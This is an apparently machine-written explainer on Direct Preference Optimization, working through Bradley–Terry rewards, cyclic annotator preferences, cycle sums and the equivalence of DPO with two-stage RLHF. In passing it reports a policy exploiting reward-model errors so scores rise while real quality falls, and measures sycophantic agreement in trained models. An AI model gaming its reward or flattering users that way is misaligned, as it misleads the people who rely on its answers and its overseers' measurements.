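# Direct Preference Optimization and Non-Transitive Preferences: Whether Training Without a Reward Model Escapes the Limits of Rewards

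## Preference data, reward models and direct preference methods

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate neural network, the reward model, to score each response, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgments.

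If people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of scores can rank all three pairs correctly. DPO trains no reward model, but whether it avoids this problem depends on what its training objective assumes about preferences. That assumption is easiest to see from the preference data and the older method, which trains a reward model.

### What a preference dataset contains

Preference training comes fairly late in building a language model. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can only continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions paired with good responses turns it into a model that answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the stages after pretraining, puts preference tuning next, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

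Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In one dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, the prompt is a Reddit post and the responses are two summaries of it. Another contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI system, each ending in two alternative replies and a label for the one that a human preferred. The records don't include how strongly the chosen response was preferred, or why.

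The preference function P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. If 80% of annotators would pick y1 over y2, then P(y1 ≻ y2) = 0.80. Each record in the preference data is the choice of one annotator drawn from that population.

The annotator population varies a good deal. In early RLHF the annotators were people, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists among the method's weaknesses that they came from a narrow and unrepresentative group. Now the annotator is often another language model. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that most modern DPO uses labels from a strong model, and he names UltraFeedback (2023) as the first prominent open dataset of this kind.

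Some developers have dropped the judge as well. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes building 200,000 preference pairs for the reasoning models without comparing the responses. For each prompt, a model with 32 billion parameters generated the chosen response, and a much weaker one with 0.6 billion generated the rejected response. Such data cannot contain a preference cycle, because each prompt has only one pair and the larger model's response is always labeled as chosen.

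For the non-reasoning models, the developers combined 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The paper also compared models trained separately on the first two sets. The one trained on GPT-judged pairs showed less sycophantic agreement (roughly, siding with the user whatever the user says), so the way developers obtain the labels affects the result.

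### RLHF, stage one: fitting a reward

RLHF starts from the assumption that every response has a hidden reward r, a single number, and that annotators' choices depend on the difference between two rewards. The usual form of the dependence is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

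The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 80 of 100 annotators pick y1 over y2, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.20, about 1.39. The model's predictions depend only on this gap, so rewards of 1.39 and 0 give the same predictions as rewards of 6.39 and 5.

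In practice r is a neural network, often a copy of the SFT model with an added final layer that outputs one number. It can also score responses that no annotator has seen. With two responses, the Bradley–Terry model can match any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1. With three responses, there are three pairwise probabilities but only two independent reward gaps, so the model cannot always match all three probabilities.

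### RLHF, stage two: maximising the reward

The second stage treats the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference policy π_ref. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of a response's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and increases as they differ more. The developer sets β, the penalty for each unit of divergence.

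The two responses from before have rewards 1.39 and 0. If the reference policy produces each one half the time, three candidate policies score as follows.

| Probability of y1 / y2 | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% / 20% | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 100% / 0% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.32 |

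At β = 1 the 80/20 policy beats every other split. At β = 0.1 departure is cheap, and the best policy produces y2 less than once in a million times. (The match between the best policy at β = 1 and the annotators' 80% is a peculiarity of that β and an even reference. It does not hold in general.)

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that strays far from the reference may get high scores that are unreliable. Without the penalty, the policy also tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

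Because text consists of discrete choices, developers cannot optimize this objective by differentiating it directly. They instead use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the policy a little at a time. This takes a lot of computation, since several large networks run together and the policy keeps generating text throughout training. PPO also has a reputation for instability. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the field, add that a policy can exploit the reward model's errors, so that its scores rise while the real quality of its responses falls.

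### What DPO changed

DPO merges the two stages. It replaces the separate network's score r in the Bradley–Terry formula with the implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the reference policy's. It then adjusts the language model until the formula fits the labels. In the example above, with β = 1, the 80/20 policy has implicit rewards of log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The gap is again 1.39, which the logistic function converts to 80%. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, DPO and the two-stage procedure have the same ideal solution.

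Each DPO training step is computationally light, and the policy generates no text during training. For each record, a program computes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the frozen reference, then calculates the loss from those four numbers. Lambert shows the loss in four lines of code and notes that computing the reference probabilities beforehand can roughly halve peak memory.

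The evidence in 2023 was encouraging but modest. On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. DPO's win rate in the same comparison was 47% with one GPT-4 judging prompt and 54% with another, so a four-point gap between methods is not wide. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO baseline. They tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own DPO model, so they compared DPO with a more compute-intensive stand-in that picks the best of 128 samples. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters.

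DPO probably spread more because small teams could use it than because of those margins. In May 2023, by Lambert's account, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most models described as aligned had only been through SFT. People didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn. Then two openly released models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, showed that small teams could do preference training, and research on it grew quickly.

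### Where developers use DPO now

Recent technical reports mostly describe DPO as one stage of training that also includes reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 reasoning models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which a program, or for open-ended tasks a language model, scores the answer. The developers measured the effect of each stage on a 7-billion-parameter model, averaging scores over about ten benchmarks. SFT alone scored 70.1. Adding only DPO raised the score to 72.7, adding only reinforcement learning raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1. These figures come from single runs, so the gap between 72.7 and 71.9 is weak evidence that DPO helps more than reinforcement learning.

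*Olmo 3* reports a second experiment, in which further fine-tuning a development model on the chosen responses alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak model's rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. The model learned something from the contrast within each pair that it did not learn from imitating the chosen responses. The Olmo developers use DPO to improve reasoning, with little reference to human preferences, which it was originally designed to fit.

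*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order for an open model trained on AMD hardware: SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning and distillation from several teacher models. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, reports that the reasoning models instead had DPO last, after reinforcement learning, to polish their conversational behaviour. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) surveys ten reports on leading image generators from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that their final stage has settled on DPO combined with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several outputs for one prompt against their average.

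Other developers don't use preference data at this stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model, Mellum 2, that goes from SFT to reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check correctness. The report's stated reason is that this avoids training a reward model, whose noise could swamp the training signal.

Lambert, who used DPO in Olmo 3, thinks it produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can achieve better results. The open reports are consistent with that view but can hardly confirm it, since the companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them.

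### Two senses of "without a reward model"

Descriptions of DPO tend to conflate the claim that it trains no separate reward model with the much stronger claim that it learns from comparisons without assuming each response has a value of its own. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) credits DPO with "eliminating the need to explicitly model rewards", and Raheja and Pochhi write that it "eliminates the reward model entirely". Both statements are correct about the engineering, because standard DPO trains no second network, but they would amount to the stronger claim if read as statements about DPO's assumptions.

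Rafailov and colleagues never made the stronger claim. Their subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, and they describe the procedure as equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model written in different variables. Raheja and Pochhi also draw the distinction further on. RLHF, in their analysis, makes two approximations: it converts pairwise preferences into one score per response, and it relies on a trained network to score unfamiliar responses. They hold that DPO removes the second and keeps the first. (Even the second half of that is generous, since the policy must itself generalise from the pairs it has seen.)

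The two senses also differ in practice. Mistral's version of DPO samples fresh pairs from the current policy and uses a trained reward network to rank them. That network takes both responses together and predicts which one wins. It need not give each response its own score, and the single score per response enters only with the DPO loss. Conversely, Mellum 2's last stage trains no reward network, but its programmatic check is a reward function.

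No method that ranks responses by giving each one a single number can represent cyclic preferences, whether the number comes from a network, a program or a ratio of probabilities. To avoid this limit, a method would have to work directly from P(y ≻ y'). One target defined this way, the von Neumann winner, predates DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues mention it in their review of earlier work. It is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. Its definition involves no reward, and DPO does not aim at it. It is still unclear what DPO learns when no reward fits the preferences, and whether any of the other losses called "reward-free" drops the assumption that a reward fits, as well as the reward network.

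## When a reward function can represent preferences

Preferences are order-representable if some reward ranks the responses in each pair as most annotators do. They are Bradley–Terry-representable if some reward, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, also reproduces the exact share of annotators who prefer each response. Circular preferences are neither. The derivation of DPO assumes that preferences are Bradley–Terry-representable, but many that contain no circle are not.

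Both tests apply to one prompt at a time, since annotators don't compare answers to different prompts.

### How consistent annotators produce a cycle

Suppose that 20 annotators rank three responses to a prompt as follows.

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 7 | y1, y2, y3 |
| 4 | y2, y3, y1 |
| 8 | y3, y1, y2 |
| 1 | y1, y3, y2 |

Sixteen of the 20 put y1 above y2, so P(y1 ≻ y2) = 0.80. Eleven put y2 above y3, so P(y2 ≻ y3) = 0.55. Twelve put y3 above y1, so P(y3 ≻ y1) = 0.60. These preferences form a Condorcet cycle, because a majority prefers each response to the next and the last to the first.

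Each annotator here has a consistent ranking, so a separate reward function would fit each ranking. The cycle appears only when the preference function pools their choices.

Three annotators are enough to produce a preference cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first annotator scores y1, y2 and y3 at 2, 1 and 3, the second at 4, 6 and 5, and the third at 9, 8 and 7. Two of the three annotators prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1, so each of these preferences has probability 2/3.

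A single person can also have circular preferences. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that someone who judges by several criteria faces the same problem as a group. If accuracy favours the order y1, y2, y3, clarity favours y2, y3, y1, and brevity favours y3, y1, y2, then a person who follows the majority of criteria on each pair has the symmetric cycle, preferring y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1.

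### Rewards that agree with every majority

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward function give y a higher reward than y' whenever a majority prefers y to y'. The size of the gap doesn't matter, and neither does the formula that links rewards to probabilities. They prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward function exists if and only if the responses contain no Condorcet cycle.

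No reward function can represent the preferences in the three-response example, because it would need r(y1) > r(y2), r(y2) > r(y3) and r(y3) > r(y1), which is impossible.

For the other direction, Liu and colleagues first line up the responses so that each one beats the next. This is always possible, even with cycles, because the line can be built one response at a time. Each new response goes just in front of the first one it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Every response in front of it beats it, so each response in the line still beats the next.

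If there are no cycles, every response beats all the responses behind it in the line, not just the next one. If a response further back beat one nearer the front, those two and the responses between them would form a cycle. Any rewards that decrease along the line therefore agree with every majority. In the three-response example, each response in the line y1, y2, y3 beats the next, but y3 also beats y1, which creates a cycle.

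Every longer Condorcet cycle contains a cycle of three responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D also beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D instead, then A, B and D do. Repeating this step reduces a cycle of any length to three responses. To test ten responses for cycles, it is therefore enough to check 120 triples instead of more than half a million possible loops.

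Liu and colleagues treat the assumption of no ties as harmless because an odd number of annotators with strict rankings can't produce a tie. When ties are possible, checking only triples can miss a cycle. If A ties with C and B ties with D in the cycle of four, no three of them form a cycle of strict majorities, but the full cycle still rules out a reward function.

Whether a reward function can represent preferences also depends on whether tied responses must receive equal rewards. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, count it as a failure when i ties with j, j beats k and k beats i. Liu and colleagues' definition allows this pattern, because a reward can rank j first, k second and i last.

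#### What a reward can still get right

A reward can represent part of the order among responses even when some of them form a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, any set of majority preferences splits in exactly one way into ordered tiers. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and each tier is either a single response or a group with a cycle running through all its members. A reward can rank the tiers correctly, and errors are unavoidable only within tiers that contain a cycle.

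Jiang and colleagues give an example of this with food. Gourmets may have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first.

The top tier may even be a single response. In one example from Liu and colleagues, y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle, but 53%, 52% and 51% of annotators, respectively, prefer a fourth response to them. A response that a majority prefers to every other response is called a Condorcet winner. No reward function can match the majority preference for every pair of these four responses, but many give the fourth the highest reward.

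#### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

The no-cycle theorem resembles Arrow's impossibility theorem from voting theory, but the two concern different questions. Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn every possible collection of individual rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options, no such rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single voter dictates the result and that the collective order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.

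Liu and colleagues instead take a single set of majority preferences and ask whether any ranking agrees with all of it. Such a ranking exists if every annotator ranks the responses identically. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how a rule behaves across all possible populations. If the majorities cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them, whatever rule is used to combine the votes. In the three-response example, a rule that adds up points for each place in the individual rankings would still rank the responses, but its ranking would disagree with the majority on at least one pair.

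### Rewards that reproduce every probability

The exact test is easiest to state using the log-odds, L(y, y') = log[P(y ≻ y') / P(y' ≻ y)]. This is positive when the majority prefers y to y', and swapping the two responses reverses its sign. Under the Bradley–Terry model, L(y, y') equals the difference in reward, r(y) − r(y').

The cycle sum of three responses is the total of the log-odds around them:

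L(y1, y2) + L(y2, y3) + L(y3, y1)

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call this quantity the curl, a term from Jiang and colleagues. They prove that the log-odds are reward differences if and only if the cycle sum is zero for every three responses.

If a reward exists, the sum is [r(y1) − r(y2)] + [r(y2) − r(y3)] + [r(y3) − r(y1)]. Each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero.

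Conversely, suppose that every cycle sum is zero. Pick any response y0 as the zero point and define the reward of each response as its log-odds against y0, so that r(y) = L(y, y0). For any two responses y and y', the cycle sum through y0 gives

L(y, y') + L(y', y0) + L(y0, y) = 0

The second term is r(y') and the third is −r(y), so L(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'). This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the proof constructs its reward function, r.

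In the three-response example, the log-odds are 1.386, 0.201 and 0.405, and the cycle sum is about 1.99. With y3 as the zero point, the construction gives r(y1) = −0.405 and r(y2) = 0.201. These rewards predict that 35% of annotators prefer y1 to y2, but the true figure is 80%. In log-odds, the error is 1.99, which equals the cycle sum. The symmetric cycle has three log-odds of 0.693 and a cycle sum of 2.08.

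The proof requires every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1. When all annotators prefer the same response in a pair, the log-odds are infinite, so no finite rewards can reproduce that probability exactly. A large enough difference between the two rewards can still approximate it to any desired precision.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) expresses the same criterion in terms of odds. For each prompt, every response y must have a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y being preferred to y' equal h(y)/h(y'). Setting h to the exponential of the reward gives the previous version. Because the odds are ratios of this form, they must multiply to 1 around any loop, but in the three-response example their product is 4 × 1.22 × 1.5, or about 7.3.

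### Preferences with a clear order can still fail

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer y1 to y2, 60% prefer y2 to y3, and 60% prefer y1 to y3. Five annotators can produce these figures if two rank the responses y1 > y2 > y3 and the other three rank them y1 > y3 > y2, y2 > y3 > y1, and y3 > y2 > y1. The majorities don't form a Condorcet cycle, and rewards of 2 for y1, 1 for y2, and 0 for y3 agree with all of them.

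But the cycle sum is 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405, not zero, so no reward reproduces the probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula. If 60% prefer y1 to y2 and 60% prefer y2 to y3, the formula implies that 69% prefer y1 to y3, not 60%. Any other function that always gives a higher probability for a bigger reward gap also fails, because the gap between y1 and y3 would be twice the gap between y1 and y2, and the two gaps couldn't both give 60%.

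Statisticians distinguish several grades of consistency between these two tests, and Okahara and colleagues set out three of them. All three apply when y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y3, each with probability at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that y1 also beat y3 with probability at least 1/2. The moderate form requires that this probability be at least the smaller of the other two, and the strong form requires that it be at least the larger.

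With P(y1 ≻ y2) = 0.70 and P(y2 ≻ y3) = 0.60, everything depends on the third probability.

| P(y1 ≻ y3) | Most demanding condition that holds |
|---|---|
| 0.78 (exactly 7/9) | Bradley–Terry |
| 0.72 | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| 0.65 | Moderate stochastic transitivity |
| 0.55 | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| 0.45 | None: the preferences cycle |

Each of the three transitivity conditions allows a range of values, while Bradley–Terry allows only one. Even 0.90 would fail Bradley–Terry because it is too high. When all three probabilities are 60%, the preferences satisfy the strong condition but still fail Bradley–Terry, so evidence that annotators' choices are transitive is not evidence that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

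The gap between the tests widens as the number of responses grows. In a statistical survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) count n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities for n responses, but only n − 1 free parameters in the model. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and nine reward gaps, so the probabilities would have to satisfy 36 independent equations. Real preferences would hardly ever satisfy all 36 exactly. The order test is much less strict, because a small change in a probability matters only if it crosses 50%. It therefore makes sense to check whether the order test fails, but to measure how far the probabilities are from satisfying the equations.

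The size of the cycle sum indicates how closely the Bradley–Terry model can fit the probabilities, but not whether a reward can get every majority right. In the three-response example, if two of the seven annotators who rank the responses y1, y2, y3 switch to y1, y3, y2, only 45% prefer y2 to y3. The cycle disappears and the majorities agree on the order y3, y1, y2, yet the cycle sum only falls from 1.99 to 1.59. By contrast, a Condorcet cycle with three probabilities of 51% has a cycle sum of just 0.12. The Bradley–Terry model can come very close to those probabilities by predicting 50% for each pair, but no reward gets all three majorities right.

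### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Jiang and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of a set of pairwise comparisons a reward can explain. They draw a graph with one point for each response and a line between any two that someone has compared, and treat the comparisons as a flow along those lines. They then use Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics, to split the flow into parts that don't overlap. One part consists of reward differences, and the rest runs in loops.

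With three responses, the cyclic part gives each pair a third of the cycle sum, which is 0.664 in the three-response example. Subtracting this from the log-odds leaves 0.722, −0.463 and −0.259. These add up to zero, so they are differences between rewards: about 0.33 for y1, −0.40 for y2 and 0.07 for y3. Measured by the sum of squares, the cyclic part accounts for 62% of the log-odds. In the symmetric cycle it accounts for 100%, and the rewards are equal.

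Jiang and colleagues call the leftover part a certificate of reliability for the ranking. The rewards above show why a ranking might need one. They rank the responses y1, y3, y2, which contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs. The order y3, y1, y2 would contradict it on only one, the narrow 55% preference for y2 over y3. The split minimises squared error in the log-odds rather than the number of contradicted majorities. DPO minimises a different error, but Wills and colleagues use the average squared cycle sum to bound how far its loss must stay above the minimum.

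In real datasets, annotators have compared only some of the pairs, so checking triples may not be enough. If they have compared only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, the data contain no complete triple, but the log-odds around the loop of four may still not sum to zero. Jiang and colleagues distinguish inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops from those that appear in triples. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general criterion that, for any finite set of responses linked by comparisons, the log-odds must sum to zero around every loop in the data. When annotators have compared every pair, zero sums around all the triples guarantee this.

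### How data collection and attention affect the test

The way developers build a dataset can make its preferences exactly representable by a reward function, regardless of what people think. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two fixed distributions, the resulting preferences are always Bradley–Terry-representable. The reward of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the chosen-response distribution to its probability under the rejected-response distribution.

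The strong-against-weak pairs for the Olmo 3 reasoning models fit this description if the two models generate independently. Say the strong model writes response a with probability 0.5 and b with probability 0.2, while the weak model writes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The pair with a chosen and b rejected then comes up with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the reverse with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The odds are 10 to 1, so the two rewards differ by log 10. Sampling pairs this way rules out cycles in the underlying preferences, so their absence is no evidence about whether human preferences over the same responses would cycle.

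Passing the test doesn't show that the reward measures quality, either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models annotators whose choices depend partly on real differences in quality and partly on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. If the default adds a fixed bonus to each response, the cycle sums stay at zero and the fitted reward includes the bonus. For example, if careful thought would favour y1 by 0.5 in log-odds but the format of y2 gives it a bonus of 0.8, the fitted reward prefers y2 by 0.3 and the cycle sums are still zero.

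The cycle sum can also be nonzero when a true reward exists. Suppose that three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but annotators are half as attentive when comparing the first with the third, which halves the log-odds for that pair. The log-odds are then 1 for all three pairs, and the cycle sum is 1 instead of 0. This rules out a Bradley–Terry reward for the recorded choices, but the annotators' considered judgments might still fit one.

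### Policies can cycle when responses do not

Developers often compare whole policies by how often one's responses beat the other's. An ordering of the responses doesn't guarantee an ordering of the policies. Munos and colleagues show this with an example based on a classic puzzle about dice. There are nine possible responses, numbered 1 to 9, and everyone prefers the higher number. Three policies each choose evenly among three responses:

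- Policy A produces 2, 4 or 9.
- Policy B produces 1, 6 or 8.
- Policy C produces 3, 5 or 7.

Of the nine equally likely match-ups between A and B, A wins five, because its 9 beats all three of B's responses and its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1. B wins five of nine against C, as does C against A. The number on each response is a reward that ranks every pair of responses correctly, and each policy's average reward is 5, but the policies beat each other in a cycle.

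The three policies can beat each other in a circle even when preferences between responses follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If each response's reward is ten times its number, the higher number wins at least 99.99% of the time, and the win rates between policies stay very close to 5/9. A policy that always produces 9 still beats all three, so the circle doesn't prevent finding the best policy when every policy is allowed. It does make it harder to rank finished models by their head-to-head win rates.

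When only some policies are allowed, the one with the highest average reward can lose to another more often than it wins. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, y1, y2 and y3, whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and a policy must produce y1 twice as often as y2. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from producing y1 two-thirds of the time and y2 one-third. Always producing y3 earns 0.69 but wins 50 of 99 comparisons against that policy. A strong KL penalty can impose nearly the same restriction by keeping the ratio of y1 to y2 close to the reference policy's.

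## How DPO relates to an explicit reward model

DPO and two-stage RLHF start from the same objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. RLHF searches for the best policy with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues solved for it algebraically, which let them write the reward in terms of the policy and train the policy directly on the preference labels. The algebra also shows which preferences the trained policy can represent.

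### From the objective to the loss

In an example with two responses, the reference policy produces y1 with probability 0.1 and y2 with probability 0.9, and β is 1. 80% of annotators prefer y1, so the fitted rewards are 1.386 for y1 and 0 for y2.

The KL divergence is an average over responses drawn from π, and so is the average reward. The objective therefore fits into one expression, the average over π of

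r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since r(y)/β equals the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm. The task is now to minimise the average over π of

log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Dividing each value by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

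π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. In the example, multiplying the reference probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 by 4 and 1 gives 0.4 and 0.9. These sum to Z = 1.3, so the best policy produces y1 30.8% of the time and y2 69.2%.

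For a real language model, computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. DPO avoids this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The first term is the implicit reward. The second term, β log Z, is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the example, the implicit rewards are 1.124 and −0.262, and adding β log Z = 0.262 to both recovers the original rewards of 1.386 and 0.

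The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels. The implicit rewards differ by 1.386, which the logistic function converts to 80%, and nobody needs to know Z. What remains is to replace the unknown π* with the policy being trained, π_θ. For a record with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ(u), where u = β log[π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

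This is the loss for training a Bradley–Terry reward model, with the implicit reward in place of r. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for annotators who rank several responses. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, and Z cancels there too.

### What each training step does

The gradient of the loss for one record is

−β σ(−u) [∇ log π_θ(y_w) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l)]

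Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight σ(−u) is the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the opposite choice. It starts at 0.5 for every record because the policy starts identical to the reference. It falls to 0.2 once the implicit rewards favour the chosen response by 1.386, and rises to 0.8 if they favour the rejected one by that much. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler method without this weight could make the language model degenerate. An appendix to the DPO paper prints the terms inside σ in the opposite order, which would give the most weight to pairs that the policy already gets right. The paper's main text and Lambert's derivation have the correct order.

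Annotators who disagree pull the policy in opposite directions. Suppose that a share P of them prefer y1 to y2, and let u be the gap in implicit reward between y1 and y2. Their labels push the gap up with strength 1 − σ(u), and the other labels push it down with strength σ(u). The net push is

P × (1 − σ(u)) − (1 − P) × σ(u) = P − σ(u)

If this is the only pair, training settles where σ(u) equals P. The gradient for an explicit reward model contains the same factor, P − σ(reward gap). If all annotators agree, P is 1 and this factor never reaches zero, so the gap keeps growing as long as training continues.

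### One implicit reward for every class of rewards

Rafailov and colleagues put two reward functions in the same class if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Reward functions in the same class predict the same preferences, since the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards. They also have the same best policy, because the constant cancels when the formula for π* divides by Z.

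They prove that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, each class contains exactly one reward function of the form β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Subtracting β log Z from any reward in the class gives this function. In the example, the resulting rewards are 1.124 and −0.262.

To see that there is only one, suppose that the implicit rewards of two policies, π and π', differ by a constant f. Then π'(y) = π(y) exp(f/β) for every response y. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so exp(f/β) must be 1 and f must be 0.

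The condition on the reference policy is mild in principle, since a language model gives every next token a nonzero probability. But Raheja and Pochhi warn that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is very small.

Rafailov and colleagues present the theorem as reassurance that DPO loses nothing, because for any reward an explicit model could learn, some policy expresses it. The converse, that every policy assigns each response a single implicit reward, matters more for cyclic preferences. It makes the policy's cycle sum zero, whatever the reference policy or stage of training. In the three-response example, the cycle sum of the annotators' preferences is 1.99, so no policy can reproduce them through its implicit reward.

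### The same fit in different variables

The first stage of RLHF looks for the reward r that makes the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO maximises the same probability, but searches over policies and scores each one by its implicit reward. By the theorem, every class of rewards has a member among the implicit rewards, and all members of a class make the same predictions. The best achievable fit is therefore the same for both methods.

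DPO and RLHF also have the same optimal policy. If r̂ is the best-fitting reward, DPO's best policy is the one whose implicit reward is in the same class as r̂. That policy is π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, which is also the exact solution to RLHF's second stage.

When deriving the loss, Rafailov and colleagues assumed that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the two procedures are equivalent even if that assumption is false. In that case, both fit the same wrong model to the same data and make the same errors.

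In the earlier example, 60% of annotators prefer y1 to y2, 60% prefer y2 to y3, and 60% prefer y1 to y3. These preferences contain no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces them. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0.272, 0 and −0.272, which predict 57%, 57% and 63% for those pairs. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, RLHF turns these rewards into probabilities of 42.7%, 32.5% and 24.8%. DPO reaches the same probabilities without computing the rewards, and its implicit rewards give the same wrong predictions.

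So if DPO could escape the limits of rewards, ordinary RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model would escape them too.

### Conditions that real training may not meet

The argument compares ideal solutions. For it to hold, both methods must use the same comparisons, reference policy and β, and the reward model must use the Bradley–Terry loss. RLHF must also solve its second stage exactly, the data must determine a best fit, and neither the reward model nor the policy can have limits on what it can express.

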